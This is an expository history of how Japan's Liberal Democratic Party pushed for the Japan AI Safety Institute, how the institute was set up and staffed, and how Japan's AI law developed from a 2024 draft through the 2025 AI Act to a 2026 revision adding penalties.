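# The LDP's AI project team and the founding of Japan's AI Safety Institute

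## The party's AI project team and its December 2023 call for a safety institute

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) studies how to evaluate the safety of artificial intelligence and helps the Japanese government set standards for it. It opened on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency. On 14 December 2023, the digital policy arm of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), Japan's main governing party, had called on the government to create such an institute, and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced one a week later. The party made further proposals on AI from 2024 to 2026, some for a law and some for a larger institute. With these proposals and the December 2023 call, we can compare fairly directly what the governing party wanted with what the government built.

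### The project team and its White Paper

The December 2023 call for a safety institute came from the LDP Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society (the digital headquarters), which works under the party's Policy Research Council. The Liberal Democratic Party's *デジタル・ニッポン２０２３* (2023), the digital plan that the headquarters issued that May, names both bodies on its cover. In early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the digital headquarters formed a Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs (the AI project team).

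The party named the people in charge in a notice of 11 May 2023, which nishio (2023) reproduced in English on a personal website. Takuya Hirai headed the headquarters. Masaaki Taira chaired the AI project team and its sister team on web3, a loose term for internet services built on blockchains. Akihisa Shiozaki was the AI team's executive director, according to a CNET Japan article that nishio reproduced as *We won't build the Battleship Yamato anymore*. All three sat in the House of Representatives, the lower house of Japan's parliament.

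The team's first product was an AI White Paper, published in April 2023. A draft of the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), dated 30 March and marked "strictly confidential", is subtitled "Japan's National Strategy in the New Era of AI". The team mainly wanted the government to write a new national strategy that took large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, as its starting point. It had questioned outside experts, one of whom expected effects on nearly all existing white-collar work. Another compared what was happening to the invention of the internal combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet. From this the team concluded that foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which chatbots run, could set off a new round of economic growth, and it opened its case with that argument. The party did not devote a paper to safety until December.

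A project team's paper becomes party policy only after the Policy Research Council approves it. Taira announced that step on social media in the spring of 2023, for the AI and web3 papers together. Members of the team then take the paper to the prime minister, as they did on 9 May. Party policy does not bind ministries, but it has influence because the prime minister is normally the party's president, as Kishida was, and because the government needs the party's votes to pass laws and budgets.

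Also on 9 May, Kishida told a group of young AI entrepreneurs and experts that the government would set up a "strategy council" on AI, as Jiji Press reported in *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023). This became the AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts that meets with ministers. The headquarters later listed the council among the results its White Paper had helped bring about. That may be right, but a prime minister's office usually needs longer than an afternoon to design a council, so either Kishida's staff already knew what the party was going to propose or they had been planning a council anyway. The same question arose in December with the safety institute.

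### Safety institutes and the Hiroshima AI Process

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that examines advanced AI models and develops methods for judging whether they are safe. Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, announced the first, the UK's own, on 2 November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit his government hosted at Bletchley Park. The government's press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, gave the institute the job of testing new types of AI and described it as a permanent successor to the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team already at work. It named the United States, Singapore and the company Google DeepMind as partners.

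The ministerial foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) makes the British reasoning plain. The minister compared the release of ChatGPT to the launch of Sputnik and admitted being surprised by how fast the technology had moved. A government surprised in this way depends on the developers to tell it what their models can do, and employing its own testers makes it less dependent.

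The United States announced its own institute around the same summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and standards. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025), the government leads the testing in Britain, while private companies largely lead the American work through a consortium. Anyone in Tokyo who wanted a similar institute therefore still had to choose between these two approaches.

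Japan had its own project under way, the Hiroshima AI Process. Kishida proposed it in May 2023, when Japan held the presidency of the G7 group of rich democracies, so that the group could work out common rules for generative AI. On 30 October the G7 leaders welcomed guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. They also told their ministers to complete a wider policy framework by the end of the year (G7, 2023), and the ministers agreed on one on 1 December. Kishida joined the British summit online and referred there to the G7 leaders' statement (The Japan Times, 2023).

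On 7 November, five days after the summit closed, the AI Strategy Council discussed how to check that companies follow a voluntary code. Officials brought a list of options, which Japan's Cabinet Office published as *AI事業者ガイドライン等の行動規範の履行確保及びAI利用の促進の検討について（案）*. Developers could declare their own compliance, get certified by a third party, or undergo outside audits. They could also exchange information with the government about safety and weaknesses in their systems. Very large systems might be subject to separate disclosure rules, since much of society could come to rely on them.

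The minutes, published by Japan's Cabinet Office as *第6回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), suggest that the members were interested but wary. One pointed out that companies holding Japan's existing privacy certificate had still had incidents recently. The member added that an audit quickly goes out of date if the model keeps learning, and that a certificate could give the false impression that someone had vouched for the whole model. Another noted that the British summit and the Hiroshima AI Process dealt with highly capable, high-risk systems, while Japanese officials were writing guidelines for nearly every kind of AI. A third thought Japan should go a step further than it had, given the British summit and a new American executive order on AI. Hideki Murai, the deputy chief cabinet secretary who led the government's AI Strategy Team, agreed in closing that a further step was needed, though the minutes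 record no proposal for a safety institute. He said he hoped to reconvene the council before the end of the year.

### The recommendation of 14 December

Five weeks later the digital headquarters published the Liberal Democratic Party's *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023), an "urgent recommendation" on making AI safe and promoting its use. It consists of a preamble and four points. In the preamble the headquarters praised the government for its speed and said that the rest of the world was already looking beyond rule-making. As evidence it listed the British summit, the British and American institutes, the American executive order, and guidelines for secure AI development drawn up by agencies from 18 countries. The headquarters limited this paper to safety and left its ideas on building up Japan's AI industry for a later one.

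The headquarters first asked the government to turn the Hiroshima principles and code into guidelines for Japanese companies, with problems and remedies set out by sector to speed up the use of AI. Most of this was already on its way, since the economy minister had promised at the council's November meeting to produce a draft by the end of the year. The headquarters went further by asking the government to work towards legislation to ensure that companies complied. In November, a council member had mentioned only in passing that transparency might one day need a law. The party returned to the idea of legislation in 2024 with a proposal aimed at the most capable models.

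Under the second point, the headquarters called for an "AI safety research institute" to be set up quickly. The institute was to work across ministries and bring in experts on national security, cybersecurity and AI technology. It was also to work closely with its British and American counterparts, help write standards, carry out studies of AI safety and train people in AI governance. The list does not mention testing models, the British institute's central job, though the headquarters may have meant "studies" to cover it.

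The third point was about money. The headquarters asked the government to "strive" to secure the funds it needed to deal with risks, promote AI use and strengthen AI development, but gave no figure. It also asked for more work on safety technology, for instance against disinformation. On 29 November, parliament had passed a supplementary budget, which adds to the regular annual one, with about ¥300 billion for AI. The government's draft of the next regular budget was nearly ready. A vague request in mid-December could not have changed much in either budget.

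The fourth point was that the government should add full-time staff at the centre to handle a growing workload. The officials on the government's two AI strategy teams all had other jobs in their home ministries, and the headquarters wanted to keep that arrangement because it tied the ministries together.

The headquarters did not say which ministry or agency should host the institute, how many people it should employ, what it should cost or what legal powers it should have. An institute can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees or a law obliges the developer to hand it over, and the headquarters did not say which it had in mind. Under the first point, it did ask for work on a law to enforce the business guidelines, but it did not link that law to the institute. The government could have met the second point with either a large laboratory or a small office that writes guidance.

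### The announcement of 21 December

The AI Strategy Council met again at the prime minister's office on 21 December, for 25 minutes. The agenda covered the Hiroshima AI Process, the draft business guidelines and the council's topics for the coming year. The institute was not on the agenda, but Kishida announced it in his closing remarks, without mentioning the party or its recommendation. The remarks are recorded in the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第７回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023). Kishida said that international awareness of AI safety was rising and that Britain and the United States had created bodies to research it. He said Japan also needed one, to study methods of evaluating safety and to draw up standards in cooperation with those bodies. He aimed to have it running by around January.

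The headquarters got less on its other points, or got what was already planned. The draft guidelines went out for public comment, with a final version due by March. Kishida promised only to consider making companies follow them, in light of international trends, and he did not use the word "law".

Early accounts of the institute's functions went beyond his remarks. Digital Watch reported in *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* that the institute might help develop software for assessing AI risks and might also accredit AI companies. The party's recommendation does not mention accreditation, but the idea resembles the third-party certification that officials had presented to the council on 7 November, which Jiji Press reported the next morning in *生成AI学習、国のデータ提供 来春にも開発企業へ* (2023).

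### Who deserves the credit

The party has a claim to credit for the institute. The prime minister announced it within a week of the party headquarters' call for one, and the two descriptions match closely. Both include standards, safety research and ties to London and Washington. The party's second AI White Paper, published in 2024, says that the government acted in line with the party's recommendation. That is true, but it doesn't show that the recommendation led to the decision, because the government may already have been planning an institute.

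The published recommendation probably did not start the government's plan for a safety institute. On 15 December, one day after the recommendation, Nikkei Asia reported that the government was already planning such a body. According to a summary of the story by Best of AI, *ChatGPT, other AI to be studied for military risk* (2023), the government expected to announce its plan at a meeting of the AI Strategy Council later that month, and it did. It intended to recruit specialists from the private sector. The new body would focus on advanced products before their release and study the risk of civilian AI being put to military use. Officials are unlikely to have worked out these details overnight.

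Some details also suggest that the plan had a different origin. The summary links it to the G7's call, under the Hiroshima AI Process, for developers to have a third party assess their models before launch. The council had been discussing such outside checks since early November. The headquarters asked for neither pre-release checks nor third-party assessment.

The party may well have pushed for the institute in private before it published anything. Party policy bodies in Japan talk to ministry officials all the time, and the idea must have taken hold between 7 November, when nobody raised it at the council, and the middle of December. Taira's team may have suggested it to officials in those weeks. It is equally possible that officials told the team what was coming and that the headquarters then endorsed a plan it liked. The public record is consistent with both explanations.

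The institute's staff leave the party out of their accounts of how the institute was founded. The Japan AI Safety Institute's January 2025 overview goes from the Hiroshima principles of October 2023 to the British summit, then to Kishida's announcement and the launch. Its slides from that summer give much the same account (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025). Little can be inferred from the omission, because civil servants rarely credit a political party with founding their office. But the account agrees with the reasons Kishida gave at the time, and even with the headquarters' own preamble, which cites the British and American institutes among its main evidence.

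The evidence suggests that the British and American announcements were the main reason for Japan's decision. Without them, neither the party nor the government would probably have asked for a "safety institute" in December 2023. Kishida would probably have announced one on 21 December even if the party had not recommended it. The party's support still mattered, because it showed ministers that the people who would vote on the institute's money wanted it to exist. If the headquarters had any influence of its own, it was most likely on the institute's make-up. The headquarters had asked for a body that cut across ministries and included the security side of government, and the institute that opened in February had the backing of ten ministries and agencies, including the Ministry of Defense.

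## The launch in February 2024 and what the institute was given

The institute opened on 14 February 2024, exactly two months after the party had asked for one. The Cabinet Office, the IPA and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced it in a joint press release. The English version, METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), cites growing international interest in AI safety and lists the institute's provisional responsibilities. The government set up the institute as an office inside an existing agency, without a new law from parliament. This was quick but gave the institute no legal powers of its own.

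Akiko Murakami, the director, joined IBM Japan in 1999 as a researcher on natural language processing and moved to the insurer Sompo Japan in 2021. At the first meeting of the ministries involved, on 29 February, she said she would run the institute alongside her job at Sompo, according to the minutes, the Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回）議事要旨* (2024). In July 2026 she was still both director and a Sompo executive, according to Japan AISI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026). Kenji Hiramoto, the first secretary-general, also headed the IPA's Digital Infrastructure Center, where the institute's staff worked.

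The meeting on 29 February lasted 35 minutes. Sanae Takaichi, then the minister for science and technology policy and later prime minister, told the officials that the institute had a wide range of work ahead and asked them to lend it people. Almost two years later, only three ministries had staff on secondment there, according to Japan AISI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI)概要と2024-25成果* (2026).

Official counts of the ministries taking part differ. METI listed nine ministries and agencies at the launch. Two weeks later the Cabinet Office counted ten, because it listed the national security and cybersecurity arms of the Cabinet Secretariat separately. The ministries of health, agriculture and transport had joined by March 2025, when they appeared in the steering committee's revised terms. The institute now gives the total as twelve, counting the Cabinet Secretariat once.

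Five public bodies also take part. They are the IPA itself and four research organisations: the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, the National Institute of Informatics, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, and RIKEN, which works across the natural sciences and computing. METI left RIKEN off its list at the launch, but RIKEN's president attended the meeting on 29 February.

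### Who decides what

Government policy on AI safety comes from a liaison council made up of senior officials from the ministries, the heads of the five public bodies, and Murakami. The Cabinet Office's science and technology secretariat runs the council under terms of reference dated 29 February 2024. The council was to meet two or three times a year.

A steering committee chaired by Murakami sits below the council and discusses the institute's own plans. It is meant to meet about once a month. Its members are mostly division heads from the ministries, along with representatives of the research organisations. A smaller group meets about once a week. Under the draft terms of April 2024, it consisted of institute staff and officials from the Cabinet Office, METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which handles telecommunications. The education and science ministry joined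 later. The secretariat, inside the IPA, does the daily work. It began with five teams, for planning, technology, frameworks, standards and security.

Murakami therefore chairs the body that plans the institute's work, but she controls little of what it needs. The council sets the policy. The IPA answers to METI and the Digital Agency, and the research organisations have their own parent ministries. If the committee needs something settled between ministries, the secretariat has to ask the Cabinet Office for help. The institute must also consult the ministries about its position before dealing with foreign institutes and report back to them promptly afterwards, according to a footnote in the Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024).

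Japan AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) called the institute's governance structure "multi-layered" and said it made quick action difficult. It also described the institute as a "virtual organization" whose people work under different rules for handling information. It noted that Britain had put policy and technical decisions together in one ministry. The institute's staff made the same complaint a year later.

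### Three tasks and no powers

The government gave the institute three tasks: to conduct surveys and draw up standards for safety evaluation, to develop evaluation methods, and to cooperate with foreign institutes, above all the British and American ones. The surveys were to cover existing safety standards, tools for checking AI systems, technology for countering disinformation, and the links between AI and cybersecurity. The institute was also to consider what test environment AI would need. To develop its methods, it was to ask companies and academics how evaluations could work in practice.

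The founding tasks are nearly all study and drafting, and they do not include the pre-release checks that Nikkei Asia had reported in December 2023. Japan AISI's *AI Safety Institute (AISI)*, a set of English slides from mid-2024, states that "AISI is not an R&D organization". In July 2024, Hiramoto noted in slides for a seminar on AI regulation that the institute was not a regulatory department either.

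The institute could not compel a company to do anything. It could not demand access to a model, order a test, delay a release or impose a fine, and developers could ignore its guidance.

### What the party had asked for

The institute fully met several of the requests the party had made in December 2023. It spanned ministries and opened quickly, and its founding tasks included standards and ties with its British and American counterparts. The headquarters had also wanted security and AI experts to take part. Officials responsible for defence, policing and cybersecurity received seats on the council and the steering committee, though giving ministries seats did not in itself add experts to the institute's staff.

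The headquarters had called for an "AI safety *research* institute" that would carry out both surveys and research. The Japanese list of founding tasks includes the word for surveys but not the one for research, although METI's English press release uses "research" as a translation. The line about R&D in the English slides confirms that the omission was substantive. The founding tasks also leave out training people in AI governance, which the party had requested, though the staff later gave many lectures and worked with Japan's aid agency to teach courses for foreign officials.

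Neither the launch documents nor the party's request specified a sum of money. The headquarters had wanted full-time staff for the government's AI strategy teams, but the institute also began with leaders who held other jobs. The institute was given no role in enforcing the business guidelines, for which the headquarters had wanted a law.

### What the institute produced by the end of 2025

The institute's first publications were "crosswalks" between Japanese and American guidance, which match the terms and concepts in one document with those in another. In April 2024 METI and the communications ministry published the final AI Guidelines for Business. The institute compared them with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and published the results that April and September. Officials had begun this work in January 2024, before the institute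 existed. Other countries had already compared their own guidance with the American framework, so a company could use the framework to relate the Japanese guidelines to theirs.

Two guides followed in September 2024, a month or two later than first planned. The guide to evaluation criteria sets out ten aspects of an AI system that its developer or provider should check, including data quality. The second guide covers red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would to find its weaknesses. In March 2025 the institute extended the evaluation guide to multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text. It also expanded the red-teaming guide with detailed procedures and reports from a trial on a prototype.

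Companies still needed expertise and trial and error to turn this advice into test questions. The institute therefore released a free, open-source evaluation tool with datasets in September 2025, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). Companies can run the tool as it is or adapt the code to their own systems. In October, about ten companies joined a task force to suggest improvements.

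Abroad, the institute took part in joint testing by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which nine countries and the European Union launched in San Francisco in November 2024. The members also compare their testing methods. At the launch, Japan and Singapore co-chaired the session on evaluating models in several languages. Japan probably had most to offer in this area, since it has its own language models and researchers who test them. In July 2025 the network published reports on its second and third exercises, and the second exercise dealt with evaluation across languages.

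Much of the technical work came from outside the institute. *AISI国際ネットワークにおける共同テスト演習について* (築地, 柏田 and colleagues, 2025), presented at a Japanese AI conference in May 2025, describes the network's joint testing on languages and cybersecurity. Only two of the seven authors listed the institute as an affiliation, and both also listed another employer, which for Murakami was Sompo Japan. The other five came from the University of Tokyo, the National Institute of Informatics and a company named SherLOCK.

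On 29 October 2025 the institute signed its first formal agreement with a developer, a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. The following month Anthropic briefed it on cyberattacks in which attackers had used Claude, including an espionage campaign by a group backed by the Chinese state.

### The Cabinet Office's assessment of January 2026

In January 2026 the Cabinet Office's science and technology secretariat gave other ministries a blunt assessment of the institute in a set of slides, *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*. The slides responded to a new party recommendation for a larger institute. The secretariat was arguing for expansion, so it had reason to dwell on weaknesses, but the institute's own publications support most of its assessment.

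The officials put the staff at 31, including people who also held posts at the IPA or RIKEN. In its slides for the same meeting, the institute counted 20 people who worked only for it. The total had barely changed in a year, since the institute had reported about 30 in January 2025. The Cabinet Office listed ¥380 million in funding from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget, which parliament need not renew. The officials wrote that, with so few people and so little money, the institute had produced only guides for companies.

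They also found that the institute could neither build evaluation tools nor evaluate models itself. It had released an evaluation tool a few months earlier, but had paid NEC, a large electronics company, and other contractors to develop it. Buying a tool is reasonable for a small office, but the skills needed to improve it, or to judge a model that behaves unexpectedly, may stay with the contractors.

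The officials considered the national research institutes a missed opportunity. The research institutes had knowledge that the AI Safety Institute lacked, but it had no authority to direct them. Its partnership agreement of August 2024 provided for joint research and advice, but according to the Cabinet Office, in practice it used whatever its partners produced. For example, the National Institute of Informatics built datasets for making the output of Japanese language models safer, and the AI Safety Institute passed them to other countries under its own name.

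The Cabinet Office then compared the institute with its British and American counterparts. The dates of its figures vary:

| | Japan | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 31, including people with other posts (January 2026) | More than 200, of whom 90 are specialists; target 300 (September 2025) | About 30; target 80 (2024) |
| Money | ¥380 million (fiscal 2024 supplementary budget) | £100 million, or about ¥20 billion (initial budget; founded November 2023) | $10 million, or about ¥1.5 billion (fiscal 2024) |
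| Access to models | None listed | Privileged access to leading models | Agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others for tests before release |

The officials concluded that Japan had overwhelmingly fewer people and less money than both countries. This is clearly right for Britain. The ratio of roughly fifty to one is not a fair comparison, because the £100 million was start-up money and not one year's budget, but no sensible adjustment would close the gap. For the United States, the figures support the claim about money but not the one about people, since the American institute had about as many staff in 2024 as the Japanese one had in 2026. However, the Cabinet Office was using an old figure for the American staff. In March 2026, Japan AISI put that figure at about 60, twice its own.

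Size was probably not the only obstacle, since the American institute, with about 30 people, had agreements to test models before their release. Japan's memorandum with Anthropic provides for sharing information, developing tools and benchmarks, and exchanging views, and the Cabinet Office's summary of it does not mention access to unreleased models. The leading developers were American companies, which gave American officials an advantage. Those officials also had a mandate to test, which the Japanese government had not given its institute in 2024.

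The Cabinet Office's last criticism, on security, was that the institute did not examine whether a model contained a backdoor (a hidden way to control it), had been designed to malfunction, or might steer its users' opinions. The institute had, however, published a survey of known attacks on AI systems in March 2025 and held several meetings with security experts. The defence ministry and the National Security Secretariat had been on its steering committee from the start.

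## The 2024 proposals for a law on frontier models and what became of them

The institute opened in February 2024 without legal powers. That month, five advisers to the governing party drafted a law on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The draft would have required developers to report to the government, or perhaps to the institute, on how they kept their models safe. Parliament passed a much weaker law in May 2025. In November 2026 the government returned to something close to the draft, and three of the five drafters were advising it.

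### The draft of February 2024

Naoto Ikegai, a professor at Hitotsubashi University, wrote the draft "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI" with four lawyers, including Atsushi Okada and Keiji Tonomura. They belonged to a working group under the Liberal Democratic Party's AI project team but wrote the draft as volunteers. It was a set of slides that left many questions open, and it was not party policy.

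The drafters argued that Europe, the United States and China were all moving towards binding rules for frontier models, while Japan relied mainly on guidelines. They described two risks. A company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process might offer a service in Japan without the government knowing anything about the model's design, training data or security. Or a large American company might share information voluntarily in normal times, but in a crisis deal first with American and European regulators because they could compel it to answer, so the Japanese government would receive less information and receive it later.

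The American case is the more persuasive of the two. It doesn't depend on the developer being hostile, and a company with business in Japan has reason to obey Japanese law. A law might achieve little against a company with no staff or assets in the country.

Under the draft, the state would designate "specified AI foundation model developers" according to the size and purpose of their models. The draft left open how to measure size, but suggested using the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) or the training data. It also left open whether developers should first have to notify the government, and whether the law should cover only models used in services offered in Japan.

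A designated developer would have had seven duties:

- test its models for safety in especially risky areas, using its own staff or outsiders
- share information about risks with other companies and governments
- invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights, the files that contain a trained model
- encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses
- let users know when they are dealing with generative AI
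- publish what its models can and cannot do
- support research on the risks AI poses to society

The proposed duties came from seven of eight voluntary commitments that 15 companies had made in the United States. The proposal left out the eighth, a promise to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges. The law would state the duties only in general terms, and companies or industry bodies would write the detailed standards. Japan already had a law of this kind for large online platforms, which the proposal cited as a model. Such a system can keep up with the technology, but it also lets companies help decide how strict their own rules will be.

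Under the proposal, developers would report regularly on their compliance to the state or to a third party, such as the AI Safety Institute. The state would review the reports, publish its findings and in some cases demand corrections. After an incident or a breach, it could order a developer to hand over information and could inspect the developer's premises.

The draft provided for financial and criminal penalties but set no amounts. One slide applied them to breaches of the reporting duty and of government orders, while the summary slide applied them to breaches of "duties" in general. The drafters had apparently not settled whether the state could punish a developer for poor safety work alone. They also wanted to strengthen the institute but did not say whether it would test models itself.

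### The White Paper of April 2024

Two months later, the party's second AI White Paper presented the drafters' ideas but took a more cautious position. It called for voluntary measures for most AI and the minimum necessary binding law for models that pose extremely large risks. The party hoped this would limit the worst dangers without losing the benefits of innovation. It was also campaigning to make Japan the most "AI-friendly" society in the world, which was hard to reconcile with heavy regulation.

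The phrase "the minimum necessary" could have meant all seven duties or hardly any. Still, the party had now accepted that voluntary measures might not be enough for the most dangerous models. In December 2023, its digital headquarters had asked only for work on a law to make companies follow the general business guidelines.

### How the government arrived at a lighter law

In August 2024 the government opened a study group on AI legislation (AI制度研究会), chaired by Yutaka Matsuo, who also chaired the AI Strategy Council. Akiko Murakami, the institute's director, was deputy chair. The minutes of the third meeting list Ikegai and Tonomura as members (AI制度研究会, 2024). Okada attended as a member of the AI Strategy Council. Business groups and a consumer organisation also had seats.

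The drafters therefore had ample opportunity to argue for their scheme, but the group did not adopt it. In its interim report of December 2024, the group favoured relying on existing laws and companies' own efforts, and legislating only where these fell short. It did want a legal basis for the government to investigate serious problems and ask companies to cooperate. By January 2025 the Cabinet Office was explaining a bill, article by article, to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills before they go to parliament.

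Parliament passed the AI Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. It created an AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of the prime minister and all other ministers, and required the government to adopt a basic plan for AI. Most of the act's provisions concern research, computing facilities, training and international rules.

Article 16 contains the government's main tools for dealing with harm. The state gathers information on how people develop and use AI, and analyses cases in which improper development or use has violated people's rights or interests. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information, and take "other necessary measures". Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with government policy, but neither article carries a penalty.

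The Act therefore fell short of even the cautious White Paper, because it places no binding safety rules on the most dangerous models. It omits the 2024 draft's designation system, seven duties and regular reports. It shares the draft's aims of promoting AI while limiting its risks, and gives the government a weak version of the draft's power to investigate.

### Was the lighter law a mistake?

The government's case for the Act was mainly economic. According to a Cabinet Office summary, Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many people were uneasy about the technology. Criminal law and industry-specific laws already covered many harms. Officials wanted a law that dealt with the remaining risks and still made Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI.

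There were also good practical reasons for caution. The drafters had not worked out which developers to designate, and a bad threshold could have covered harmless models or missed dangerous ones. They had also pointed to American rules that rested on an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Parliament could strengthen the Act later, since a supplementary provision requires the government to review it as circumstances change.

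Requests without penalties also had some effect. After foreign video generators produced clips resembling well-known Japanese works, the government and the LDP asked companies to act, and some made improvements, according to the LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026). But these disputes were public and put companies' reputations at risk, and a developer has less reason to volunteer information about a dangerous weakness that nobody else has noticed.

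The best evidence against the Act comes from the government's experience with Article 16. The news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* that some companies did not cooperate with the government's inquiries. The Cabinet Office paper behind the report does not name the companies or the inquiries, so it is hard to tell how serious the refusals were. But Article 16 was supposed to give the government at least a reliable view of what was happening, and any company could decline to provide one. This is close to what the drafters had warned about in 2024.

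Critics on the left objected to voluntary rules for another reason. In August 2026 a government panel approved transparency principles for generative AI companies, again without legal force or penalties. In *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き* (2026), Shimbun Akahata, the Communist Party's newspaper, called the rules gutted and complained that they neglected the protection of rights. Its main concern was copyright, which the 2024 draft did not address, so a law on frontier models would not have satisfied this objection.

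On balance, parliament had reasonable grounds to put off detailed safety duties in 2025. The decision to leave out any penalty for ignoring an official inquiry is harder to defend. Such a penalty would have burdened cooperative companies very little and did not depend on finding the right technical threshold.

### The party asks for penalties

The party had reached a similar view by 19 May 2026, when its AI and web3 subcommittee published White Paper 2.0. The subcommittee asked the Cabinet Office to consider measures, including penalties, against bad-faith companies that ignore requests under Article 16. It was particularly worried that Japan's government would know less than others in an emergency, because the United States, Europe and China had broader powers to demand information.

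The subcommittee made a weaker request about regular reporting, asking the government to "continue considering" whether companies whose AI is important to society should report on their safety arrangements. It described the 2024 draft here as the foundation of the AI Act. That overstates the link between the two, since the government had left out much of the draft, including some of the parts the subcommittee was now requesting.

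Japanese lawmakers usually want evidence of a problem before they legislate. The subcommittee argued that with AI this could mean waiting for a serious accident, and that parliament should update the law before one happened. It cited Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release in April 2026 because it could find large numbers of unknown software flaws. The subcommittee also asked the government to at least double the staff of the Cabinet Office's AI policy office, partly to enforce the Act.

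Ikegai, Okada and Tonomura were in the working group that advised on White Paper 2.0, so they had advised the party in both 2024 and 2026. In between, they took part in the government's study group. This makes it hard to separate the party's influence on the law from that of a few experts whom both the party and the government trusted.

### The review of October and November 2026

A Cabinet Office working group set up to review the Act first met on 28 October 2026. Ikegai, Okada and Tonomura held three of its seven seats. Akihisa Shiozaki, once executive director of the party's AI project team and now a state minister at the Cabinet Office, opened the meeting. He said that debating whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer enough, which was also the theme of White Paper 2.0's chapter on trust.

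日本時事新聞 summarised the minutes, which do not name the speakers. One member thought the law might now need to require some disclosure. Another pointed out that Article 16 assumes a violation has already occurred, and asked whether the government could demand reports when there was only a danger of one. Others worried that companies unsure whether the law applied to them would hold back, or that only Japanese firms would bear the burden if the government could not enforce the rules abroad.

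On 11 November officials proposed new binding rules only for specified risks from AI above a certain level of performance. These risks were mainly the use of AI in cyberattacks or in terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and models that behave unexpectedly with grave results. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else.

The group heard from six companies that day. Anthropic called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported clear rules and government oversight for frontier developers, including a risk report every six months. Its support is more credible because the rules would apply to Anthropic, though a large company can bear the cost more easily than a small one. Anthropic also asked that one evaluation and one report be valid in many countries. Google opposed duties that apply before a model's release and wanted incident reports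 mainly for cases that had caused serious harm in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, asked for protection of trade secrets and for rules that also apply to foreign companies.

According to 日本時事新聞, the outline of 18 November took up many of these points. The law would apply to foreign services that are used to a certain extent in Japan, but probably not to companies that only build another provider's AI into their own products. The outline also settled a question that the drafters had left open in 2024 by rejecting direct penalties for how companies develop or use AI. Companies would be punished only if they failed to report or did not comply with the government's demands.

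| | Draft of February 2024 | AI Act of May 2025 | Outline of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Designated developers of foundation models | Businesses that use AI, in general terms | Providers of high-performance AI services, including foreign ones |
| Safety duties | Seven | None beyond cooperating with government policy | Measures against specified risks |
| Reporting | Regular reports on compliance | Voluntary answers to inquiries | Reports of serious harm, and answers on demand |
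| Penalties | Financial and criminal, amounts undecided | None | For failing to report or disobeying orders |
| The institute | Might receive reports | No enforcement role | Larger role, still undefined |

On 27 November the government's advisers presented an outline of the bill, which the government intends to finish soon and submit to parliament, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). Companies would have to report serious incidents and could be punished for disobeying orders, according to a longer version of the story in Tuoi Tre News (2026). The Japanese news agency Kyodo also mentioned the danger of AI getting out of control as a reason for the bill, as IT之家 (2026) reported in *日本拟修改人工智能法*.

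The Jiji story gives no figures for the penalties. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) puts them at up to ¥100 million (about $628,000) for companies and a year in prison for individuals, but this comes from a small technology site and needs confirmation. If the figures are right, the maximum fine would be below the $1 million maximum under American state laws such as California's, and far below the European Union's, which can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A leading developer could easily afford it, so the threat of prison and the publicity of a formal order would probably matter more.

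The November outline lists a larger role for the institute among the points to write into law, but does not define it. That role depends largely on how the government decides which models are powerful enough to regulate. The European Union and California use the amount of computation spent on training. One member of the working group warned that capable models will need less and less computation to train, so the government would also have to measure what models can do. The institute is the obvious body to do this. The outline describes it as already carrying out safety evaluations of models, although in January 2026 the Cabinet Office had found that it could not evaluate models itself.

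## The December 2025 recommendation and the institute's expansion

The government can give the institute a larger role in the revised AI Act only if the institute has staff able to do the work. The party took up the staffing problem almost a year before the November 2026 outline. On 19 December 2025, its digital headquarters and AI and web3 subcommittee issued an urgent recommendation solely about the institute, which then had about 30 staff. That same day, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered a larger expansion than the party had recommended.

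### Two goals and five requests

In the recommendation, the Liberal Democratic Party set the institute two goals: to have AI developers around the world commission it to evaluate their frontier models before announcing or offering them, and to be able to assess cybersecurity now that both attackers and defenders use AI. At first, the institute would depend on other public agencies and private bodies for its evaluations while it built up its own skills and research facilities. The party also wanted it to sign cooperation agreements with the leading developers.

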